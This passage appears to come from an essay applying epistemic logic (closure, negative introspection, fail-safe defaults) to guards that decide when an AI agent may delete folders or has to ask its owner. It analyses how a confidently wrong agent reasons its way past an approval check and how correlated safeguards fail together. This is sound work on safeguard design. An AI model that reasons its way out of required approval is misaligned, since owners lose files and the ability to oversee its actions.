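A failure of closure alone can't make an agent that follows the permission rule lose files, because whatever the agent takes itself to know is still true. But many real guards combine the two rules, for example "delete if you know that deletion is safe and don't know that anyone has objected". An agent that fails to work out that an email amounts to an objection will delete the folder against its owner's wishes.

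### Refusing by default

Security engineers have long preferred the permission rule. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles, under the name fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, which people soon notice, while a mistake in one that excludes people tends to let in someone who shouldn't have access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

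This argument works for omissions. Failing to recognize that a deletion is safe is like leaving an authorized user off a list. But confidently believing that an unsafe deletion is safe is like adding a stranger to the list, which lets the stranger in. Refusing by default therefore protects against failures of closure but not against failures of truth. It is still the better rule for deletion, because the permission rule loses files only if the agent has a particular false belief, while the exclusion rule can lose them through ignorance alone.

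The principle also assumes that refusing is the safe choice, which depends on the action. In another of Halpern's programs, processes in a network have to spread a value. Each process that knows the value sends it to every neighbour except those it knows already have it. This exclusion rule is sensible because a process that fails to infer that a neighbour has the value only sends an unnecessary message. A false belief that a neighbour has the value is worse, because that neighbour may then never get it. By the same reasoning, the folder agent should make a backup unless it knows that there is one, and delete a folder only if it knows that deletion is safe.

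### Why the asking rule doesn't ask

The asking rule handles failures of closure well, though it makes the agent ask some needless questions. It fails in the first row of the table, where a question would have saved the files. Deletion isn't safe there, so the agent can't know that it is, but the agent believes that it knows and so never asks.

Stalnaker (2006) explains why in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*. He uses "belief" to mean subjective certainty, so he accepts the conviction principle, that an agent that believes p also believes that it knows p. He also assumes that an agent believes whatever it knows and that its beliefs are consistent. Let p be "deletion is safe", and suppose the agent believes p although p is false.

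1. The agent believes p, so it believes that it knows p.
2. By the truth axiom, it doesn't know p.
3. Suppose it knew that it didn't know p. It would then also believe that it didn't know p.
4. That contradicts the belief in step 1, and its beliefs are consistent.
5. So the agent doesn't know p, and it doesn't know that it doesn't know p.

Step 5 is a failure of negative introspection, which van Ditmarsch and colleagues call the most debatable of the axioms. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Pacuit 2012) also shows that negative introspection and the conviction principle can't both hold for an agent that makes confident errors. The designer's K keeps negative introspection, while Stalnaker keeps the conviction principle. Negative introspection fits an agent when ordinary code applies the test, because the code can check whether a "done" line settles the matter and ask if it doesn't. The conviction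 principle fits a model that consults only its own certainty, since nothing prompts it to ask when it is confidently wrong.

Stalnaker also proved a more general result, which *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2016) reports:

*An agent believes p exactly when it doesn't know that it doesn't know p.*

Steps 1, 3 and 4 show that an agent that believes p doesn't know that it doesn't know p, whether or not p is true. Now suppose that the agent doesn't believe p. Stalnaker assumes that agents know what they don't believe, and this agent would believe p if it knew p, so it can infer that it doesn't know p. If it asks exactly when it recognizes its ignorance, it will therefore ask whenever it is uncertain, but not when it is certain and wrong.

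The last inference uses closure. An agent without closure may be uncertain about p without concluding that it doesn't know p. A designer should therefore make asking the default, as in the "else" line above, rather than wait for the agent to report that it doesn't know.

Halpern, Samet and Segev show in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief* (2009) that if knowledge is simply true belief, negative introspection fails for p exactly when the agent believes p and p is false. They find this explanation unsatisfying, because true belief is too weak to count as knowledge. But a designer can learn from it that the cases the asking rule misses are precisely those where the agent is confidently wrong. Requiring negative introspection as well would rule out false beliefs altogether, as they also show. That wouldn't make the agent better, because it amounts to assuming that the model is never wrong.

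In Stalnaker's own system, the asking rule misses more than this. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* gives a three-world model in which an agent believes something true without knowing it. Such an agent is certain, so it doesn't ask. If it deletes a folder that happens to have a backup, nothing is lost, so a designer who counts lost files won't notice that the agent should have asked.

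A rule could have the agent ask whenever there might be anything it doesn't know, but a theorem of Rathke's limits this idea. Let Ω be the set of all worlds and KΩ the set of worlds where the agent knows the trivial statement that one of the worlds in Ω is actual. In standard models KΩ contains every world, but Rathke doesn't assume this. By closure, an agent that knows anything also knows the trivial statement, so outside KΩ it knows nothing. Suppose that in some world the agent knew it was outside KΩ. That world would then be outside KΩ by the truth axiom but inside it by closure, which is impossible. So the agent never knows that it is in such a world. When it learns something new, it can find out that it lacked knowledge before, but not whether it still does.

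The designer can instead require the agent to ask even when it has no doubt. Saltzer and Schroeder use "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access to something, which gives someone a chance to judge whether the access is needed. If the owner has to approve every deletion, the agent's certainty makes no difference. But the owner must also approve all the safe deletions, and may start approving them without looking.

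### How one false belief leads to others

To spare the owner, a designer might require approval only for deletions that nobody can undo. The agent could then reason as follows:

1. The folder is backed up.
2. If the folder is backed up, its deletion can be undone.
3. If its deletion can be undone, no approval is needed.
4. So no approval is needed.

Suppose statement 1 is false but the model treats it as settled. Although statements 2 and 3 are true and the reasoning is valid, the agent has removed the check that could have caught its mistake. Closure alone leads to this result, and an agent that reasons better will reach it more reliably.

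It also makes a second safeguard much less effective than it seems. Suppose the test for deleting and the test for skipping approval each wrongly pass once in 100 unsafe cases. If their errors were independent, both would pass in one case in 10,000. But if both rely on the belief that the folder is backed up, they fail together in one case in 100. The second test should use separate evidence, such as whether the storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days.

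An agent without closure might stop at statement 1 and ask for approval after all. But it might also fail to notice that its beliefs conflict. Suppose that it has stored these three:

- The tool backed up every folder on last night's list.
- This folder was on last night's list.
- The tool didn't back up this folder last night.

Any two of these could be true together, but not all three. The consistency axiom doesn't rule out believing all three, because it forbids only believing a statement and its denial. An agent with closure would infer from the first two that the tool backed up the folder, which directly contradicts the third, so it couldn't hold all three consistently and would have a reason to check the backup. An agent without closure can keep all three. It may draw the inference when it decides whether to delete the folder, then use the third belief when it writes its report to the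 owner.

*Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* defines belief by Stalnaker's equivalence but drops positive introspection for knowledge. Under these assumptions, even an agent that reasons well can believe p and believe q without believing "p and q", although it never believes both a statement and its denial. A check that compares the agent's beliefs two at a time can therefore miss a contradiction among three or more of them.

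### Which repair fits which mistake

Each of the four views of the knowledge test can fix the problems in some cells of the table. The matches below are again derived from the definitions.

| Result to prevent | Repair | What the repair depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The permission or asking rule deletes after a false "safe" | an outside observer's test for K, written in ordinary code | a model of the system that includes the crash |
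| The same | acting only where all remaining hypotheses agree | the true hypothesis being among them |
| The same | comparing the files before deleting | a comparison tool that works |
| The same, if the designer accepts some losses | a threshold for degree of belief | accurate probabilities |
| Any rule keeps the folder after a false "harmful" | requiring evidence before the agent accepts "harmful", and looking for evidence of "safe" | a tool that can settle the question |
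| The permission rule keeps the folder, or the asking rule asks, after missing "safe" | comparing the files, so that the agent needn't infer the answer | the same |
| The exclusion rule deletes after a false "safe" or a missed "harmful" | evidence that shows the harm or, for a missed "harmful", a change to the permission rule | someone having thought of that harm, if the rule stays |

The exclusion rule is the hardest to repair. Suppose a better test corrects a false "safe" to "not known". Under the permission rule the agent now keeps the folder, and under the asking rule it asks. Under the exclusion rule it still deletes, because it doesn't know that deletion is harmful. Only evidence of harm can stop it, so the designer has to anticipate every kind of harm.

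The outside observer's definition of knowledge doesn't fix failures of closure by itself. It counts the agent as knowing every consequence of its information, including those it hasn't worked out, so some program still has to work them out. A version-space learner does this when it checks every remaining hypothesis. A threshold for degree of belief can make these failures worse if the guard applies it to the premises, since two premises at 0.95 can have a conclusion at only 0.90. The guard should test the probability that deletion loses nothing, rather than the separate probabilities that there is a backup and that a backup would be enough.
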